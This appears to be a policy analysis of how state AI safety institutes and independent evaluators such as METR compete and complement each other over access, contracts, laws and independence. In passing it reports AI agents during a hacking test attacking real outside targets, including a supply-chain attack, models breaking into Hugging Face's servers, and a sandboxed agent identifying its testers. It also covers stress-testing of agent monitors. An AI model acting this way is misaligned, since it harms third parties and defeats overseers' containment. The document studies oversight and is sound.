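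The main product was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR could not have made this estimate from an ordinary test of one finished model.

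In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, although bank inspectors have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

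None of this would have happened if state testing had fully crowded out independent access. But METR might have got inside sooner, or into more companies, if governments had not been testing models. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents and the public pressure that followed did more to bring about the October arrangement than anything the state institutes did. METR is also the best-known independent evaluator, so its success is weak evidence of how developers treat the testers who told Axios that their testing windows had shrunk. A developer could host six METR staff in its office and still give a lesser-known evaluator only slow access over a shared connection.

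### What AISI and CAISI receive

AISI has broad access, and had tested more than 30 models by mid-2026. METR had produced eleven partnership reports since 2024, although a single report can cover several models. AISI's exact terms with developers are not public. In its account of its first year, AISI said good testing needed a "helpful-only" version of each model, which answers requests that the released version would refuse. It also asked for ways to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, and the developer's own test results.

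For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got much of what AISI had asked for. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, raw chains of thought, some benchmark scores and updated answers to the questionnaire from the spring pilot. METR doesn't mention being able to train the model further. So on an ordinary pre-release test, an independent evaluator can get access similar to what a state institute wants, at least from a developer that already knows it well.

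METR has an advantage over the government institutes in working inside companies. Nonprofit staff carried out the first two embedded assessments, and neither AISI nor CAISI is known to have an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic. But a developer may find it harder to refuse a government than a nonprofit.

CAISI's position has been less secure. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation, according to Transformer. CAISI kept testing frontier models, and seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models hit by export controls only days before the model went offline. If developers were giving government institutes priority access, one would expect CAISI, which has the Commerce Department's backing, to be in a stronger position.

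CAISI and AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. This could also help independent evaluators, because the two institutes would use less of a developer's quota and staff time if they divided the tests than if each ran all of them.

### The 2024 argument over the bottleneck

In 2024, Anthropic and METR staff disagreed on an internet forum about why there was so little outside evaluation. An Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to carry out a strong audit, and pointed out that METR itself said it did not fill that role. He therefore thought requiring such an audit was a "fabricated option", something that sounds possible but isn't. Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts to comment on its capability and safeguard reports, and to fund new evaluators.

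Another participant objected that Anthropic could do much more with existing evaluators by promising METR access before each release, improving that access and letting METR publish its findings.

METR conceded part of Anthropic's point. It had limited capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer's models at short notice. It also didn't want to discourage competitors by appearing to have the field covered. But it thought developers' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that needed few METR staff, such as placing an employee inside a developer to observe its processes. If METR ever had a formal arrangement and then missed an evaluation for lack of staff, it expected both sides to say publicly that this was METR's fault.

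Later events mostly support METR. In March 2026, Anthropic let a METR employee work inside the company for three weeks. METR could easily have spared one person for that long even in 2024, but Anthropic had since become more willing. In September, after the summer's incidents, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. METR had grown by then, but its growth cannot explain why two competing companies made similar promises within weeks of each other.

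The Anthropic employee's point is also valid, and it matters more as access improves. The investigators at OpenAI lacked people as well as access. If METR placed a team as large as the one at Anthropic at each of the five developers that have joined its pilots, it would use 30 of its roughly 35 staff and have almost nobody left for its other research. If more developers grant access, the shortage of evaluators will become a greater constraint than access, and a state institute that hires experienced researchers will do more harm than it did when those researchers had no access anyway.

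### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A developer also controls which of its employees an evaluator can speak to, and on what terms. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company explained them publicly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

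The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

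Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. If OpenAI's account is right, the case shows that a developer needs rules on what its staff may share, even with an evaluator it has invited. If the researchers' account is right, an employee can lose his job for helping such an evaluator. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may share may tell outsiders less. This would damage embedded assessment more than ordinary testing, because embedded evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff.

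The dismissals did not end METR's work on OpenAI. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. No state institute was reported to be involved in the dispute, so it is evidence of developers' control over independent evaluators, not of competition from governments. AISI depends on similar conversations with developers' technical staff, so it too would probably learn less if OpenAI's employees became more cautious with outsiders.

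## How state institutes and laws create work for independent evaluators

Governments can also create work for independent evaluators by buying tests, funding research, giving away software or requiring developers to let outsiders assess them. State institutes create some of this work directly, but legislators would probably have created much of the rest even if the institutes did not exist.

### What AISI has bought from evaluators

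AISI began with few researchers and bought some of the tests it needed, so at that stage it and the private evaluators were complements. In January and February 2024, its parent department, DSIT, signed three contracts on its behalf without competition. Gryphon Scientific, a research firm in Maryland, got £267,618 (DSIT, *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes*, 2024). Pattern Labs, which later became Irregular, got £195,434 for work that included cyber evaluation (DSIT, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*, 2024). The nonprofit Rethink Priorities got £155,012 to write tasks for testing AI systems (DSIT, *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')*, 2024). Each time, DSIT's reason for skipping competition was that nobody else could supply the service.

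AISI kept hiring outside evaluators as it grew. In September 2024 it gave Pattern Labs a second contract, worth almost £460,000 (PublicTechnology). A team from the firm was to meet an AISI researcher every week for six months and supply new attacks on models, protections against those attacks, and harmful requests that models should refuse. AISI then paid £298,630 to Faculty, the firm that Accenture now uses for its work inside Anthropic, to map the safeguards of several closed models and the ways around them (AISI, 2024). In December, Rethink Priorities won £545,000 for private hacking tests that involve finding a hidden string (DSIT, 2025).

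Rethink Priorities' British arm won the largest contract in July 2025, worth £5 million, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Eighteen months earlier, DSIT had thought only one supplier could do each job. The number of willing suppliers had probably grown, though some of the 18 may have been ordinary consultancies with little experience of frontier models.

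Some of Rethink Priorities' money may have gone to Apollo Research. Until it became a company in 2026, Apollo was legally a project of Rethink Priorities, which received donations on its behalf. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) said that AISI had contracted it to build tests of deception, and that it had had only two commercial contracts. The £155,012 contract fits this account in date and subject, but the official notice does not name Apollo. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) lists a company called Crystal Peak as the key subcontractor for the £545,000 contract, so that contract went at least partly to somebody else.

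AISI was one of Apollo's first two paying customers, when Apollo badly needed money. Apollo's leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. Some of the people it wanted to hire took industry jobs instead, because it could not make offers quickly enough or match the pay. A £155,000 contract would have paid for one or two researchers in a team of 15.

The seven contracts come to about £6.9 million, roughly a tenth of AISI's funding for a single year. At £200,000 per researcher per year, that pays for about 35 researcher-years. In the earlier illustration of competition for staff, independent evaluators lost between 0.08 and 0.43 of a researcher for each person the state employed. If AISI had employed 100 technical staff throughout 2024 and 2025, the evaluators would have lost between 16 and 86 researcher-years. The contracts would more than offset the loss if the supply of researchers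 responds quickly to demand, and offset about two fifths of it if supply is nearly fixed.

AISI's contracts probably helped independent evaluation less than it appears. Irregular might otherwise have sold the same hours to a developer, in which case AISI's money changed the customer but added little work. AISI also chose what its contractors worked on, and a private firm that builds hacking tests for AISI to run helps state evaluation at least as much as independent evaluation.

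Not all of AISI's outside spending goes to evaluators. AISI awarded one contract, worth £1.875 million, to the large consulting firm Capgemini. In the contract notice, DSIT (2025) explained that AISI was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". AISI also agreed to pay £5 million to Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, according to DSIT (2025). Prolific's volunteers take part in experiments such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not easily do alone. Together, these two contracts are worth about as much as the seven with evaluators.

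### Grants, European contracts and British assurance

AISI's grants are harder to count as support for evaluators. METR lists AISI among its funders but gives no sum. AISI also paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research and how to test for it, and in 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities. But much of its grant money supports other kinds of safety research. For example, its Alignment Project, which had £27 million from AISI and other funders by February 2026, backed 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. The Challenge Fund is closer to evaluators' work. According to DSIT (2025), AISI set it up to support outside experts on evaluations, tools and remedies.

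The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, relies more openly on private evaluators. It offered €9.08 million for technical help, split into six lots, five of them on particular risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The group will supply the office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

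SecureBio (2026), another member of the group, announced the award as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI. METR has a smaller contract with the European office to help assess loss of control.

These contracts exist because the AI Act requires the office to monitor models, and the office had too few people to do so alone. Each organisation's share of the money is small, though. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, and at least half a dozen organisations share the one that FAR.AI leads.

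Britain also wants a domestic industry in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and work as their makers claim. In February 2026 the government published the contract for a new Centre for AI Measurement, which will help create testing tools and run research with "a focus on highly capable AI systems", according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). It will also help firms develop and check new assurance products, as set out in Find a Tender (2026). The centre's work could make frontier tests cheaper to build and their results easier to compare. But it gives developers no reason to buy these tests, and most customers for assurance are businesses that use AI, whose concerns differ from those of frontier developers.

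### Shared software

AISI released its Inspect software in April 2024. Before then, evaluators often wrote their own. Apollo, for example, had built a set of programs for running its tests and planned to keep extending it.

Inspect handles the steps that most evaluations share. The evaluator supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a scoring rule. Inspect sends each task to the model, runs the tools the model calls, such as a command line, and records every step. It can score an answer by checking for an exact match, such as the hidden string in a hacking test, or have a second model grade a longer answer. An evaluator can run the same test on models from several developers without rewriting it.

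AISI has since added much to the original program. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests. In 2025 it released a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to stop the agents from reaching other systems. Later releases help evaluators to analyse the long records that agents produce, and to stop a test once its result is precise enough. In June 2026 AISI published parts of the engineering behind its own evaluations.

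The nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It has moved these measurements from its own earlier software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which is free software from a state institute. METR then built Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of Inspect evaluations in the cloud, and released it as open-source software in 2026. METR says Hawk's users include "at least one government unit", which it does not name.

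Of the ways the institutes help independent evaluators, Inspect is the easiest to credit to them, because AISI's own engineers wrote it. Its benefit to each evaluator doesn't shrink as more use it, whereas a researcher can only work for one employer at a time. If Inspect saves a team of 15 the work of one engineer, it frees about 7% of the staff. The saving is smaller than the work of writing Inspect from scratch, because evaluators had alternatives, including software METR had already written.

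### What laws and codes require

Legal requirements may be the largest source of future work for independent evaluators. American legislators have shown interest in independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys the American laws and bills, and Charnock and colleagues quote the main European and Illinois rules.

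| Measure | Who must have an assessment | Who may assess | Could a free state test replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developers that sign the code | Qualified, independent external evaluators | Possibly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | A third party that the developer retains | Probably not |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations that the state designates | Nothing to replace |
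| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Probably not |

Developers sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". AISI is qualified, external and independent of the developers, and the phrase does not require evaluators to be private. If the European AI Office accepted AISI's tests, developers could meet this duty by using a free state service instead of hiring a private evaluator. The office could prevent this by asking for a private evaluator as well, but developers would then have to pay for something they could get free.

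Illinois will create a different kind of work, because its auditors must check whether a developer complies with the law, which among other things requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A hacking test can show whether a safeguard works, but the auditor must also find out whether the company followed its own procedures. The law should therefore help firms that examine documents and interview staff more than firms that attack models. A separate provision requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which may embarrass developers that use none but doesn't force them to hire any.

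California's law lets an organisation earn designation as an IVO by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require anyone to hire one. Developers may still want an assessment from an IVO if insurers, large customers or courts come to expect it. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has opted for a small pilot in which the state can choose up to five IVOs to test AI systems against its risk standards.

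The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require assessments twice as often as Illinois does. Assessors would have to verify that developers were mitigating catastrophic risks, which could require testing models as well as reviewing company practices. CAISI is part of the department that would license the assessors, so it would be more likely to help oversee them than to compete with them for work.

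### How much work this would create

The market for compulsory assessments could be small. There are about five frontier developers, so assessing each one every six months would mean ten assessments a year. METR's eleven-week stay at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 0.6 of a person-year. Ten assessments on that scale would occupy only about six people full-time.

METR mostly studied one question there, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each assessment covered five areas such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, security and internal use of AI in similar depth, the work would need about 30 people. That is close to METR's whole staff but modest compared with AISI's technical team.

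Repeat assessments could make the market much larger. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that an IVO's finding apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, so an updated model would need a new review. It also recommends that IVOs assess products made by the many companies that build on frontier models. A model might need an assessment if a company used it to screen job applicants, but not if the company only used it to draft emails. Most of that work would require little expertise in catastrophic risks, though, so METR and Apollo might get little of it.

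### Whether the institutes caused the laws

State institutes seem to have played only a limited part in creating this legal demand. Ohio legislators introduced a bill for voluntary IVO licences in December 2025, Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut passed its pilot in May. All three came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, so that incident cannot have started the movement either, though it may have helped later measures such as California's law in September.

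Public opinion also favoured action. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed AI down. Few respondents are likely to have heard of CAISI.

The institutes probably influenced the content of the laws more than legislators' decision to write them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill under which CAISI would be the main body licensing IVOs to assess frontier models. Such a role is easier to propose when an agency already employs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. OpenAI proposed that month that CAISI write standards for private assessors and certify those that met them. If either plan becomes law, a state institute will be directly responsible for some crowding in, because it will decide which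 evaluators get the work.

### The case for government-run assessment

Some experts doubt that the United States needs a private industry for this. Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. OpenAI wanted the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified. Khan pointed out that hardly any such organisations exist and asked why the government shouldn't do the work itself.

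Khan compares the plan to FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, in which accredited private firms carry out assessments. This makes sense for cloud services because there are too many for the government to assess directly. That reason mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has about five developers. Government assessors might be ready sooner than a new industry, and the companies they assessed would not be paying them. They would also have easier access to the classified information about weapons and cyber-attacks that private firms lack.

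The estimate of 30 people supports Khan, since a government could clearly employ that many. But CAISI appears to have only about 30 staff now, and they already have other work. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would also have to test the most capable models before release, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded.

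Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power, because running tests costs much less than training models. Congress has been reluctant to pay for many experts. When a House committee advanced the $20 million funding bill in June 2026, Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the sum to $100 million a year and lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each person cost $500,000, including computing and other costs, $20 million would pay for 40 people and $100 million for 200.

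If CAISI hired 170 more people to become an agency of 200, independent evaluators would have between 14 and 73 fewer staff than otherwise, on the earlier illustrative figures. They would also miss out on the compulsory assessments that a law based on IVOs would have brought them. Compared with having no new law, though, they would lose no existing customers, and CAISI might buy more from them, as it has from SecureBio.

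Khan's argument is convincing for a small number of regular assessments, and supporters of IVOs therefore have to explain why the United States needs a new industry. The argument is weaker on independence, because a government assessor is independent of the developer but not of the government. The Trump administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Khan accepts that using both state and private assessors would be reasonable if new model versions and internal uses multiplied the work. OpenAI's proposal also let developers share models with private evaluators before or during CAISI's tests. Respondents to a survey cited in *Key Institutional Considerations* thought that combining IVOs with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone.

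### Who would get the licences

If governments choose private assessors, large firms may get most of the work. Suppose keeping a licence costs $300,000 a year in paperwork, insurance and security checks. A consulting company that does ten assessments a year can cover this by charging an extra $30,000 for each, while a nonprofit that does one has to cover the full $300,000. If the country requires only ten assessments a year, a single large firm could do them all.

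AISI's contracts are one example of such requirements. DSIT's standard terms for the £545,000 of hacking tests called for £5 million of employers' liability insurance, though DSIT agreed to accept $2 million of cover from Rethink Priorities. Either side could also end the contract with a month's notice at the close of the financial year, because the department was unsure of its next budget. Early termination would barely affect a big consultancy, but a small evaluator might have to lay people off. DSIT could relax its own terms for a supplier it wanted, but a licensing agency may have less freedom to do so.

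However, small organisations did well in AISI's largest competition for evaluators, and strict rules on independence could help them do well again. California will designate only organisations that can demonstrate their independence, and Ohio's bill would require independence from the AI industry. METR would find independence easier to show than Accenture, which has business ties to Anthropic.

METR refuses money from AI companies, which may still exclude it from this work, because it could not be the paid auditor that an Illinois developer has to retain. *Key Institutional Considerations* discusses an alternative in which a common fund collects the money and pays the evaluators, so that no developer pays its own assessor. METR would then have to decide whether a share of a compulsory levy on developers still counted as money from AI companies.

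## Whether state and independent evaluators can replace each other

Crowding out does little harm if the remaining evaluator can do the work of the one it displaced, but running the same tests isn't always enough. If a private firm was the only evaluator free to publish its results, the public loses access to such results when the firm stops testing, even if AISI runs identical tests.

State and independent evaluators already do some of the same work. In July 2026, AISI reported that one of its teams had stress-tested the monitors that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving AI agents. METR did similar work at Anthropic in March, and at OpenAI in October with Redwood Research. Either could probably replace the other for this kind of testing if developers gave them the same access.

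### Secrets and security

Governments have information that private evaluators lack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says a particular benefit of state testing is that a state body can use national security expertise when it assesses a model. An independent virologist can judge whether a model's answer agrees with published science, but not whether it comes close to something a government keeps secret. AISI also has personal ties to the intelligence services. According to Transformer, its interim director in September 2025 was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

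Government institutes' access to classified knowledge is a large advantage in evaluating weapons and cyber-attack risks, but it is nearly useless for some of METR's work. To find out whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, an evaluator needs confidential information from the company. Classified knowledge also makes results harder to publish, so the public may have to trust an institute's findings without seeing the evidence.

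Developers might expect a government to guard an unreleased model better than a nonprofit can, and METR's record in 2026 gives them some reason to. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that attackers who stole METR's key for public models in March ran up a $600,000 bill before anyone noticed. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and Ottenheimer says the key had no spending limit. In May, attackers probing METR's systems tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

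AISI has had security problems too. In April 2026, an AI agent it was testing in a sandbox identified AISI and one of the people running the test, despite the institute's countermeasures. A more serious failure that summer affected people outside the institute.

### The pause in AISI's hacking tests

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against targets outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

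AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes made before restarting them. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI said it could resume most of its evaluation work.

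The pause gave developers about two months to take their riskiest hacking tests elsewhere. No public record shows that any did, though a developer could have hired Irregular in August to replace one of AISI's tests without announcing it. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause, but this is little evidence that developers were replacing AISI's tests. METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the pause, and it specialises in what agents can do alone rather than in hacking. AISI also kept testing models, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

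A shift to private evaluators could have been too small to notice. If the pause stopped 20 AISI testers from working for eight weeks, about three person-years of work would have been lost. With a crowd-out coefficient of −0.3, independent evaluators would have done about 0.9 of a person-year of extra work, perhaps spread over several firms. Developers may also have preferred waiting a few weeks for AISI to negotiating a contract with a new evaluator. They would have more reason to switch if AISI closed permanently.

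An increase in private testing would also have been hard to interpret. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, so developers had reason to buy more outside tests whether or not AISI was available.

The pause is better evidence about the risk of relying on one evaluator. If AISI had displaced every private firm that runs high-risk hacking tests, nobody outside the developers and other governments could have run them during those two months. But a second evaluator would have helped only if it did not have to stop for the same reason. METR said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

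### Political pressure on CAISI

In April 2026, CAISI's own government removed Collin Burns as director after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The centre also seems to have changed its name again, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

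CAISI kept testing models throughout, but the public lost access to its findings. For foreign models, another government partly filled the gap. AISI's July posts include a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The two institutes may have finished the work before June, or the ban may not have covered joint publications. AISI also tested other open models by itself that month and found that two recent ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

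Independent evaluators could have filled this part of the gap without permission, because anyone can download and test an open model. Replacing CAISI's assessments of closed American models would have been harder. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, but it had been publishing such evaluations for years and would probably have published this one anyway. It also could not reproduce findings that relied on classified information.

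The ban is a poor test of crowding out because it reduced what the state published while government testing was becoming more important. After Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, the administration reversed its earlier opposition to security reviews of AI and considered making them compulsory, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August it completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. At most, the ban could have shown whether independent evaluators publish more when a state institute publishes less.

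Nothing similar is publicly known to have happened to AISI, which publishes often. But a minister could restrict it, and it was once less open. An early profile by Raconteur found that AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations.

Independent evaluators face political pressure too, mainly over who gets work. Curi reported in September that some White House officials thought the existing groups were too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported a lot of AI safety research. If the government begins licensing assessors, it could refuse to license such groups, but it would find it much harder to silence them. METR's president, Chris Painter, didn't need the administration's approval to give the Senate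 written testimony about AI agent incidents on 30 September.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR can criticise a government freely, but it needs a developer's consent to publish that developer's secrets. In its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

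The redactions make METR's central estimate hard to check. Bot Mutiny describes the main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

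METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check that figure against most of the evidence METR saw, and METR warns that much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The science of loss of control over AI is so young that companies seldom make precise claims for an evaluator to verify. Experts need to see the evidence to argue about what it means and gradually agree on a standard.

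Still, the public learned things through METR's access that it would not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

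An evaluator that has seen the hidden material can also say whether the company had good reason to hide it. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance.

AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, so it would probably have had to accept similar redactions. A law could change this for both private and government evaluators by giving them a right to the evidence and specifying what they may publish.

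### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no and rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR to a bank inspector. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Some of the evidence for the first complaint came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work by that standard.

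Curi describes a particularly awkward case in which one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. METR also says it refuses developers' money. AI companies and safety officials argue that people from the developers are well suited to testing models.

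METR's replies address financial conflicts of interest better than personal ones. Refusing developers' money removes an obvious reason to please them, but it doesn't make it easier to publish a harsh report about a friend's employer. METR also depends on developers in other ways. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, yet METR uses free tokens from Anthropic and cannot assess the company without its permission.

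Ottenheimer makes a related complaint about METR's investigation at OpenAI, based on the terms METR disclosed. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. For their first two visits, they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the full set on the third visit. They analysed the material with about $400,000 of donated credits for an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could redact the report, and METR accepted some of its suggestions on emphasis and tone. Ottenheimer compares this to an airline choosing which flight records crash investigators may read.

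This comparison is fair, but it supports legal powers for evaluators more than it supports state evaluators. Crash investigators can demand the flight recorder because the law entitles them to it. AISI and CAISI, like independent evaluators, have no comparable legal right.

METR's recent reports count against some critics' stronger claim that evaluators dare not criticise developers for fear of losing access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the small sample and the wording of the questions made the survey nearly useless as evidence of overall risk. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the company's models had plausibly already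 crossed an early-warning threshold.

Anthropic gave METR more access after the May criticism, so evaluators don't automatically lose access for criticizing a developer. But METR may be an exception, because shutting out the best-known evaluator would attract attention, while a small firm could lose a contract without anybody noticing.

Gyges is right about staff and authority, and METR has not claimed otherwise. It has said that its early work with developers was neither an audit nor meaningful oversight.

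OpenAI has also fallen short of the promises made in September. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo and the AI research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices but says they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

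### Many evaluators with the same outlook

If state and independent evaluators all make the same mistakes, they check each other less than their number suggests. If each evaluator finds 60% of a model's serious dangers and their misses are unrelated, two evaluators together find 84% and five find 99%.

Now suppose that a fifth of the dangers are ones no evaluator thinks to look for. Each evaluator finds three quarters of the rest, which is still 60% of the total. Two evaluators then find 75%, and five find just under 80%. Adding more evaluators never raises the share above 80%.

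State and independent evaluators may well share blind spots, because their staff, donors and tools overlap. Christiano has ties to METR, the American institute and OpenAI's foundation. Jade Leung of AISI used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, where METR's founder also worked. Several evaluators have the same donors, and many use the same testing software. Two of Apollo's co-founders went to Goodfire, so the views of OpenAI's four assessors may not be fully independent of one another.

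*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns of both industry and ideological capture. Its authors think that current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks and on models by themselves, and neglect the harm that AI products do in everyday use. Some of them work for evaluation organisations with this broader focus and would benefit if policymakers agreed. But another evaluator like METR would probably miss this kind of harm.

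People with similar careers can still disagree, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over the February report shows. State institutes bring in people from intelligence and cyber security, who may notice things that a former OpenAI researcher would not. AISI therefore probably adds more to METR's work than a second METR would. If that is right, losing all the independent evaluators would do more damage than losing the same number of staff spread across state and independent evaluators.

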